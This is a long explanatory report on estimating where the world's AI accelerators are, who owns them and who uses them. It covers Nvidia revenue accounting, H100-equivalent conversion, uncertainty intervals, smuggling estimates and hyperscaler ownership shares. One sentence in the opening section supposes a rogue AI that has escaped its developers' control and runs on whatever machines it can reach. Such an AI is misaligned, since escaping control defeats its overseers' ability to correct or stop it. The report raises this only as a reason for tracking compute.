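# How well is it known where the world's AI accelerators are?

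## What does it mean to say where an AI chip is?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models. The most common kind grew out of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies first sold for video games. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones in turn. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and the Trainium, and Huawei sells its Ascend line in China. Manufacturers mount several accelerators in a server, and the biggest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. AI developers use these chips for research, for training and for running the finished models behind their products, according to *AI Chip Users*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that supplies many of the public estimates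 in this field.

No public register records where these chips are, who owns them or who runs them. This gap most directly affects the officials who enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. Enforcement officers therefore want to know whether a chip is still in the country where the seller was allowed to send it. Researchers who study the balance of power in AI care more about which companies control the chips than where the chips are. Others ask whether people could deny computing power to a rogue AI, a system that has escaped its developers' control and runs on whatever machines it can reach. They need to know who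 could switch off which machines, including those at sites too small to matter much to anyone else.

These groups all ask where the chips are, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### One server, several countries

In a hypothetical example, Nvidia designs a server's chips in California, a foundry in Taiwan makes them, and a Taiwanese manufacturer builds the server around them. Nvidia invoices the manufacturer's purchasing office in Singapore for the chips. A financing company in Ireland buys the finished server, an operator installs it in a data centre in Malaysia, and a software firm in Germany rents it over the internet.

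The server is physically in Malaysia, the host country. The owner's home country is Ireland, the user's country is Germany and the billing country is Singapore. The first three matter for different reasons. Malaysia can send inspectors to the building or cut its electricity. Ireland has legal authority over the company that owns the server, and the work that relies on its computing power is done in Germany. An outsider can learn very little from the billing country beyond where a company does its accounting.

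Throughout the AI industry, a company's home country can differ from the countries where it operates. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sorted positions in the AI supply chain by whether a country is home to the firm or to the activity. Swiss companies have links to nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection is enough by itself to establish government control. The same caution applies to servers.

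A deal reported in March 2026 resembles the imaginary server. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with a cloud company called Aolani to deploy about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a Singapore venture-capital firm among its investors, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The host country is therefore Malaysia, and the owner's home is the Cayman Islands or Singapore, depending on how far up the chain of ownership one looks. The user is Chinese, though ByteDance planned to use the machines for research outside China and for customers worldwide, and it has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. The distinction matters legally because American export rules restrict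 where sellers may ship advanced chips but do not necessarily restrict who may use them through a foreign cloud, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) points out.

Leading AI companies normally rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They would therefore barely appear in a list of chip owners, even though they are two of the world's largest users.

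Of these countries, the billing country is the easiest to mistake for a chip's location, because Nvidia broke down its sales that way for years. In the quarter to October 2024, it booked $7.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, where customers centralised their invoicing, but said in the same filing, reproduced by CapEdge, that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 instead sorts revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, as edgar.tools' *Segment Information* shows. Under the old rule, Singapore made up 22% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025, according to the filing quoted by Wccftech. When Nvidia (2026) restated that quarter under the new rule, which changed only how sales were classified, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together made up about 2%.

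The new rule doesn't identify the host country either, because Nvidia classifies sales by the headquarters of its *direct* customers, many of which are server makers and distributors that resell the chips. The sale of chips for the imaginary server would be counted under Taiwan.

### What each kind of evidence would record

Because there is no register of AI chips, researchers estimate where they are from records made for other purposes. Analysts divide chipmakers' revenue by an estimated price per chip to estimate how many were sold. Buyers' filings and earnings calls indicate how many of those chips each large company bought. Customs offices record goods that cross a border, although the two countries' records may disagree. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports (*Trade data consistent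 with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Lists of known clusters compile public information from companies and journalists about individual large installations. Analysts also use satellite images and power data to estimate how much electricity a site can supply to its computers, and from that how many chips it could hold. AI developers sometimes disclose how much capacity they use.

| Kind of evidence | Where it would put the imaginary server |
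|---|---|
| Chipmaker's revenue, by billing location | Singapore |
| Chipmaker's revenue, by direct customer's headquarters | Taiwan |
| Owners' filings | Ireland, or the home of whichever company stands behind the financing |
| Customs records | Out of Taiwan and into Malaysia, if it travelled directly |
| Lists of known clusters | Malaysia, if the site is large and public enough to be listed |
| Satellite images and power data | Malaysia, with owner and user unknown |
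| Developers' disclosures of capacity | Germany, if the firm publishes anything |

A source that locates chips well may not show who owns or uses them. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* combines satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves draw, at a campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. The estimate is 473 megawatts, enough for the equivalent of 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The entry gives the campus's precise location but lists the chip owner as unknown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a list of clusters, warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many of the listed systems are open to remote customers.

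Ownership data have the opposite weakness. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not cover which country hosts the chips, and Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, without strict legal or financial tests. It may list a data centre under a technology company's name even if the company holds it through a joint venture or a special financing vehicle. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the tenant's. This is sensible if the aim is to show who controls computing power, but readers could misread the totals. For example, the Chinese total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it would not include ByteDance's machines in Malaysia.

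### Stock, shipments and chips that are not yet running

Shipments are the chips delivered in a period, such as a quarter. The stock is the number that exist on a given date, which is all past shipments minus the chips since scrapped. Estimates rarely subtract scrapped chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up deliveries from 2022 onwards and does not deduct retired chips, on the grounds that accelerators last several years and recent sales are much larger than older ones. This reasoning is sound for a world total. If shipments doubled every year, the latest two years would account for three-quarters of all shipments to date, so retiring a large share of the older chips would reduce the total only modestly. The reasoning is weaker for a single owner that bought early and has bought little since.

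A chip is also counted in the world total before it does any work. Nvidia and its rivals book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The server then has to be assembled and delivered to the final buyer, and installation can take weeks or months more. The imaginary server's chips therefore enter the world total while they are still on a factory floor in Taiwan, before any have reached Malaysia. Waiting for power or a building can add to the delay, and Nvidia warns investors that shortages of land, electricity and finance could hold up its customers' deployments.

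Two reports from November 2026 show how far export approval can be from actual use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that American officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China, but that the records label them "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding permission for large-scale imports. The stored chips belong in an estimate of the world's stock but not in an estimate of what Chinese companies could run that month, because they were not in use.

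Chips that have been diverted can also be hard to distinguish from chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's study of smuggling cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The missing chips might have gone to China or might still be in a warehouse, and import records alone are not enough to tell which.

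### Adding up unlike chips

A count of chips treats a weak one and a strong one alike. To get round this, analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), using as the yardstick the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the highest number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip's specification promises, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips:

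H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

An 8-bit operation is a calculation on low-precision numbers, which are now precise enough for much AI work. Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for chips that do not support the 8-bit format.

A company's or country's share of the world's AI accelerators can depend heavily on whether we count chips or computing power. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, 30,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and 10,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. A Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's rated speed, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), and the TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's speed. The fleet therefore equals about 52,800 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Trainium2s are 60% of the chips but 38% of the computing power, while the TPUs are 20% of the chips but 44% of the power.

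A chip's rated speed is its theoretical maximum. Chips do less in practice when they have to wait for data from their memory or from other chips in a large cluster, or when their software is immature. Epoch AI acknowledges that its conversion ignores the particular strengths and weaknesses of each chip type. Sometimes the rating itself is uncertain. Published 16-bit ratings for variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, as You and colleagues report. H100e is still the best common unit available, and it works well for fleets of similar chips, but it is less reliable for ranking a fleet of Ascends against a fleet of Nvidia chips.

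### What a 90% interval claims

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.01 million to 2.55 million. This means Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true number lies within that range, a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. If an estimator is well calibrated, the true number should fall outside about one in ten such ranges.

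The ranges mostly come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for every uncertain input, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result becomes the headline figure, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results. For example, You et al. put the price of AMD's MI300X accelerator between $10,000 and $15,000, with every price in that range equally likely. If AMD sold $1 billion worth and nothing else were uncertain, the central estimate would be 80,000 chips, with a 90% interval of about 68,000 to 98,000.

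The estimate depends entirely on the price band, which rests on press and analyst reports. If AMD's big customers in fact paid $8,000 per chip, the true count would be 125,000, well outside the interval, and running more simulations would not have revealed the error. The interval covers only the uncertainties the estimator thought to include. Where Epoch AI gives a figure without an interval, it has no probability model for that figure, so the lack of an interval does not make the figure more certain.

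Uncertainty ranges are much wider for some questions than for others. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. For chips smuggled into China through 2025, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the top is more than five times the bottom.

One company can be certain to have more chips than another even when their estimated ranges overlap. Suppose Nvidia has sold either 8 million or 12 million chips, and that company A always takes 25% of them and company B 20%. A then has 2 to 3 million chips and B has 1.6 to 2.4 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips in both cases because both companies' counts rise and fall with the same total. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own ownership figures. It also applies to estimates by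 country, since an error in the world total moves every country's count in the same direction and can leave their ranking unchanged.

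## How many accelerators have been made and sold?

Most estimates of who owns AI chips start from an estimate of how many exist. Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so analysts infer them from financial data. The most complete public attempt is Epoch AI's chip sales dataset, which adds up separate estimates for six chip designers. Its total for sales through the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e.

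### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the computing power in the dataset, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's accounts are the most reliable starting point for an estimate. Each quarter the company splits its data-centre revenue into compute, which is mostly accelerators and servers, and networking, which is the equipment that connects them. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

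The model then divides this revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not publish a regular breakdown, but its executives discuss the split on earnings calls. They said, for example, that the Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. The last step is to divide each model's revenue by an estimated price:

chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price per chip

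For example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from the Hopper generation, meaning the H100 and its upgrade, the H200. That share of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 compute revenue is about $82 billion. Epoch AI puts the average Hopper price in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000. At those prices, $82 billion would be about 2.6 million to 3.3 million Hopper chips.

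The 80% is a round figure for two years. In this year, the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, brought in about 13% of compute revenue and Blackwell about 11%, which leaves roughly 76% for Hopper. That share, a small deduction for software and a mid-range price of $28,200 give a total of 2.7 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for calendar year 2024 add up to almost the same number.

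Most of the uncertainty in the chip count comes from price, because Nvidia reports the revenue directly. Press and analyst reports of H100 prices ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some did not distinguish a chip from a server. One cost breakdown suggests that a complete eight-chip server sold for about 38% more than its chips alone, so when Nvidia sells a whole server, some of the compute revenue comes from other parts. But a 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at only about 20% of its data-centre revenue, so the average premium should be well below 38%. Epoch AI widened its price ranges instead of modelling servers separately. It also raised the Hopper ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly in response to a sales total that Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed, so that total is not a fully independent test of the model.

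Blackwell prices need more guesswork. Most Blackwell chips ship in racks of 72, and estimates of the rack price run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or about $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Some of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately. Epoch AI concluded that the evidence pointed to $35,000–40,000 per chip for the first Blackwell racks, then used $33,000–42,000, which it called "a somewhat unprincipled widening". The wider range reflects Epoch AI's judgement about how wrong the reports might be, not a statistical analysis of invoices.

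### Google's TPU

Until 2026 Google used its TPUs itself or rented them to cloud customers, so it had no chip sales to report. It pays Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65–70% of this revenue and networking chips the rest, which implies $8–8.5 billion for accelerators. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose its spending with Broadcom, about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. This leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's accelerator revenue was about $13 billion, with roughly 90% of it, or about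 $12 billion, coming from Google.

A TPU has no market price, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of its parts. It adds up the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them and smaller items such as the circuit board, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v7 costs Broadcom $4,600–5,500 to make. At a cost of $5,000, plausible margins of 50–65% give a price of $10,000 to about $14,300. That is a spread of 43%, compared with 20% from the uncertainty in the cost. Epoch AI infers the margin from executives' remarks, including a denial by Broadcom's chief executive that it had fallen to 45–50%. One research firm put the price at $8,000, against Epoch AI's median of $12,000.

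The number of TPUs depends even more on which versions Google bought. A v7 costs about three times as much as a v6e, which Broadcom was making in the same period, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate the mix. How much an error in the mix matters depends on whether one is counting chips or computing power. The table uses Epoch AI's central prices and rated speeds to show what $1 billion buys. It can't be used to compare value for money, because Nvidia's prices are what customers pay and the TPU prices are what Google pays its supplier.

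| Chip | Price used | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 | 82,000 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | $28,200 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

If an analyst moves $1 billion of Nvidia revenue from Hopper to Blackwell, the chip count falls by about a quarter but the computing power nearly doubles. The split between generations can therefore affect an estimate of Nvidia's total in H100e more than price does. Moving the same sum from Google's TPU v6e to its v7 cuts the number of chips by two-thirds but the computing power by only about 14%. At least for these two versions, estimates of Google's computing power therefore depend less on the split than estimates of its chip count do.

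Google's share of Broadcom's business has become harder to isolate as that business has grown. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. For the previous quarter, Epoch AI followed management's guidance in attributing 60% of the AI chip revenue to accelerators, and assumed that Google accounted for 85% of that part. That assumption becomes weaker with each large customer Broadcom adds. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and double the computing power of the quarter before.

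### Amazon and AMD

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips and does not regularly report how much it earns from them. Epoch AI relies mainly on a single statement from February 2026, in which Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". This could mean that the chips were running or only that they had arrived. The figure may be too low for the end of 2025 if it counts only running chips, and too high because Amazon gave it five weeks later. Epoch AI therefore keeps 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10%.

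Before Amazon's statement, Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large sites built for the AI developer Anthropic held about 1 million Trainium2 chips. It then estimated the total by assuming that these sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The two weakest inputs were the chip count at the larger site, in Indiana, and Anthropic's share, which Epoch AI calls a rough guess. Moving either one across its range changes the estimated total by half or more.

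The number of Amazon's other chips is now less certain than the number of Trainium2s. Estimates for Trainium1 and a related chip, Inferentia, in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Even a million of them would provide only about 20% of the computing power of Amazon's own chips, because each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. Epoch AI left out the newer Trainium3 when it made these estimates in February 2026, because it had too little evidence about volumes.

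AMD sells accelerators to outside customers, as Nvidia does, but reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI has to estimate the split, which is the weakest point of its model. In the second quarter of 2025, accelerators might have brought in 25–40% of AMD's $3.24 billion of data-centre revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Converting that revenue into a number of chips also requires an estimate of their price. For the Chinese designers, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates of Huawei's output with figures from Cambricon's annual report.

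### How the uncertainties combine

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the inputs for Nvidia, Google and AMD. In the Nvidia example, one run might draw a Hopper share of 78% and a price of $26,000, which gives 3.1 million chips. Another might draw 75% and $31,000, which gives 2.5 million. Within a run, one input often raises the estimate while another lowers it, so the 90% interval is narrower than the range from the lowest possible estimate to the highest.

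Errors in quarterly sales estimates offset each other less over a year if they tend to be in the same direction. Epoch AI's intervals for quarterly Hopper sales in 2024 run from about 15% below the central figure to 18% above it. The interval for the whole year would be about 2.5 to 2.9 million chips if the errors in the four quarters were independent, and about 2.3 to 3.1 million if they were all in the same direction. The wider range is more realistic because Epoch AI uses one price range for the whole year, and if customers paid less than it assumes, they probably did so in every quarter.

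### Checking the count against the parts

Epoch AI also compares its sales estimates with the supply of parts needed to make the chips. An accelerator contains one or more logic dies, which do the calculations. A foundry cuts these dies from a silicon disc called a wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and feed them data quickly. TSMC joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. If the estimated sales required more memory or packaging than the industry produced, the estimates would be too high.

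Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the parts each one needs, adds an allowance for units that fail during manufacture, and divides by world supply. A million of Nvidia's B300 chips, for example, contain 288 million gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that would cost about $4.3 billion, while the entire HBM market was worth about $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Factories use up the memory and packaging about eight weeks before a finished chip is sold, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of those parts to the quarter before the sale.

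By this method, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of the most advanced logic wafers. An earlier version by Epoch AI, which assumed a longer delay between making a wafer and selling a chip, put the wafer share at about 12%. Wafer supply is therefore almost useless for checking the sales estimate, because sales could have been several times higher without exhausting it. Packaging capacity is a much better check, because if the four companies' true output in 2025 had been more than about 15% above the estimate, with the same mix of chips, they would have needed more CoWoS capacity than TSMC had.

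That ceiling is only as accurate as the estimate of packaging capacity. TSMC does not publish the figure, but trade reports put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. For the first quarter of 2025, a meaningful share of Epoch AI's simulation runs needed more packaging than existed. For the whole year, the probability of needing more than existed was close to zero for packaging and about 5% for memory. Capacity does not set a minimum for the number of accelerators made, because a factory can leave capacity idle and other designers can use it.

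The check is also not fully independent, because it starts from the same sales estimates and its figures for the parts in each chip are estimates too. Bank forecasts help a little. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For Google's chips that year, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 and Epoch AI 51,000. JP Morgan counts everything under Broadcom, which may include chips for Meta, but it has not published its method, so Epoch AI cannot explain the difference.

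Data on parts can also show what sales figures for American chips leave out. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies did not use 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. This fits reports that Chinese companies stockpiled memory before American export controls took effect that December.

### The latest total and how fast it is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first world total, more than 15 million H100e, in January 2026. Nvidia's published accounts then ran only to October 2025. The later figure of about 20 million covers sales to the end of 2025. Fewer chips were running by then, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 12 million if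 they take two quarters.

The same figures imply that cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 31 million by mid-2026. Adding up quarterly sales gives about the same total. Companies bought about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and if purchases kept growing at their recent rate, they bought about 11 million more in the first half of 2026.

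The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales took off, it was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted one trend to the whole period since 2022 and so mixed the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter to July 2026.

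Epoch AI gives the 20 million for the end of 2025 as a round figure without an interval, but its other estimates can be used to calculate a rough one. The calculation here assumes that Nvidia's chips made up 60% of the total, or 12 million H100e, with the same error of about 15–18% as its quarterly figures. It also assumes that the other 8 million have Epoch AI's typical range, from two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. If the two errors are independent, the world total was between about 17 million and 25 million H100e. Most of this uncertainty comes from companies other than Nvidia, even though they supply less than half the computing power.

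### What the total leaves out

That range covers only the chips that Epoch AI tries to count, which exclude gaming GPUs, Nvidia's professional graphics cards and Nvidia's chips for cars, although some owners rent out their gaming GPUs for AI work. Data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, so its other products are a much smaller business. Epoch AI also leaves out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the omitted designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because no large sales have been reported.

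Omitting some chips makes the estimates for others too high. Epoch AI's model sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre card, to zero because Epoch has little information about them. The L40's revenue stays in Nvidia's compute total, so the model counts it as revenue from other chips, mostly the H100. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. If that was right, the model would have added 65,000 to 98,000 H100s that Nvidia never made, while leaving out a larger number of cheaper cards.

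A model that starts from revenue also leaves out chips that a company has made but not yet sold, even though these chips have already used up memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s when the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

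In the other direction, the total still includes chips that have failed or been scrapped. Epoch AI assumes that chips last about three to six years. Its quarterly data put 2022 sales at about 0.3 million H100e, so if all those chips had been retired by the end of 2025, the world total would fall by only 1.4%. Retiring all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 would lower it by about 8%. A count of individual chips would fall by a larger share, because older chips are less powerful. The roughly 3.2 million chips sold in those two years had the computing power of only 1.6 million H100s.

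### What private trackers add

Several research firms sell their own counts of accelerators. Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026), for example, covers shipments, revenue, average prices and the cost of parts. The main advantage of these services is information from suppliers that does not yet appear in company accounts. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says it told clients in August 2025 that orders for Google's TPUs had risen sharply, and in September that Anthropic would take at least 1 million of them. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. A model based on Broadcom's reported revenue would have counted these chips only after Broadcom delivered them.

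The firms sell these estimates and generally do not publish the calculations behind them, so outsiders can see that two trackers disagree but cannot find out why. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Combined with other reports about Trainium2, that total implies about 1 million older chips, while SemiAnalysis's production chart implies about 200,000. Epoch AI could not resolve the difference because it did not know how Omdia had divided its total between old and new models.

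Epoch AI publishes its code and assumptions, so anyone can change a price and see how that affects the result. But many of the assumptions come from the private firms. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for H100 and Blackwell prices and for Huawei's output, and it measured the bars in a SemiAnalysis chart to estimate when Amazon received its chips. If Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on a number, both may be relying on the same unpublished source.

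## What do company records show about who owns the chips?

Buyers publish even less about their chips than chipmakers do. The most detailed public breakdown, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, therefore divides the estimated world total of about 20 million H100e among the largest customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

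### Dividing the total

Chips that a hyperscaler designs for itself are the easiest to assign to an owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns every TPU made through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, because there were no known deliveries to outside buyers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because many companies buy them. Epoch AI takes the hyperscalers' combined share mainly from Nvidia's remarks and each company's portion from analysts, then compares the results with what the companies spent.

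Nvidia's executives often tell investors what fraction of data-centre revenue comes from "large cloud service providers" or "hyperscalers". In 2024 and 2025 they usually said about half, whichever term they used. Epoch AI takes the cloud providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the hyperscalers to be those four plus Meta. The distinction matters because Meta probably accounts for around a tenth of data-centre revenue.

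Epoch AI relies on two analyst firms to estimate the split between companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that, through January 2025, Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sets and converts them to shares of data-centre revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's total. For example, Meta's 9.5% of total revenue becomes about 11% of data-centre revenue (9.5 ÷ 0.88), and Microsoft's share comes to about 21%.

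These estimates describe 2024, but 2025 matters most because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year. Epoch AI had to extend the 2024 shares to 2025, and it checked them against capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it would have spent about $21 billion on Nvidia products in 2025, or 30% of its $72 billion of capital spending. Epoch AI calculated that this proportion would have been lower than in 2024, which seemed wrong for a company whose spending was growing so fast because of AI. It raised Meta's share to about 13%, or about $25 billion.

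The evidence for that change is thin. When Epoch AI sketched a separate model that estimates chip purchases directly from capital spending, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both lower than the shares it adopted.

Epoch AI's estimate for Oracle involved more guesswork, because the only analyst estimate was Omdia's figure for 2024. Oracle's capital spending in the year to November 2025 was about $35 billion, half of Meta's, which would suggest that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. But Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, so Epoch AI settled on 7–8%. That would be just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle had installed 250,000 H100e at one campus in Abilene, Texas, by September. That would be about half of the total, which seems plausible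 for Oracle's largest project.

The last step turns shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, so each dollar buys them more:

chips per dollar, relative to the average customer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. If *h* is one half, the formula adds 3–6% to their chip counts.

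### How firm the results are

| Owner | Main evidence | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom's accounts for TPUs, analysts' shares for Nvidia chips | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Meta | Analysts' shares and capital spending | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| CoreWeave (installed chips only) | Its own figures for chips and power | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 |
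| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Estimates for its two large data centres in Memphis | 550,000 | None given |

Google's 5 million H100e are about a quarter of the world total, and three-quarters of them are TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates the uncertainty range for Google's total by treating errors in its TPU count and its Nvidia purchases as independent. If both estimates were too low or both too high, the range would widen to about 4.0–6.1 million, but Google would still be ahead of Meta.

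Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for the 71%, but its other estimates allow a rough test of how much the figure could change. It estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e of computing power by the end of 2025, and that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's total. If they actually owned 55%, their share of the world total would fall from 71% to about 68%.

An accounting mistake has already had an effect of that size. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the dataset counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until 15 April 2026, once under Oracle and again under "Other", the category for owners it does not identify. This added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. The extra million would have lowered the hyperscalers' share from 71% to 68%, which probably explains why an Epoch AI newsletter put it at about two-thirds.

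The estimated growth since early 2024 may also be slightly too high. Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023, so its figure for early 2024 leaves out the older TPUs that Google already owned.

### Nvidia's newer figures

The 71% is still Epoch AI's latest estimate, but Nvidia has since begun to publish more than executives' remarks. Starting with the quarter that ended in April 2026, it has split its data-centre revenue into two categories. Hyperscale, as Nvidia defines it, covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, while the other category covers AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Nvidia also restated its earlier results on this basis. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the latest quarter.

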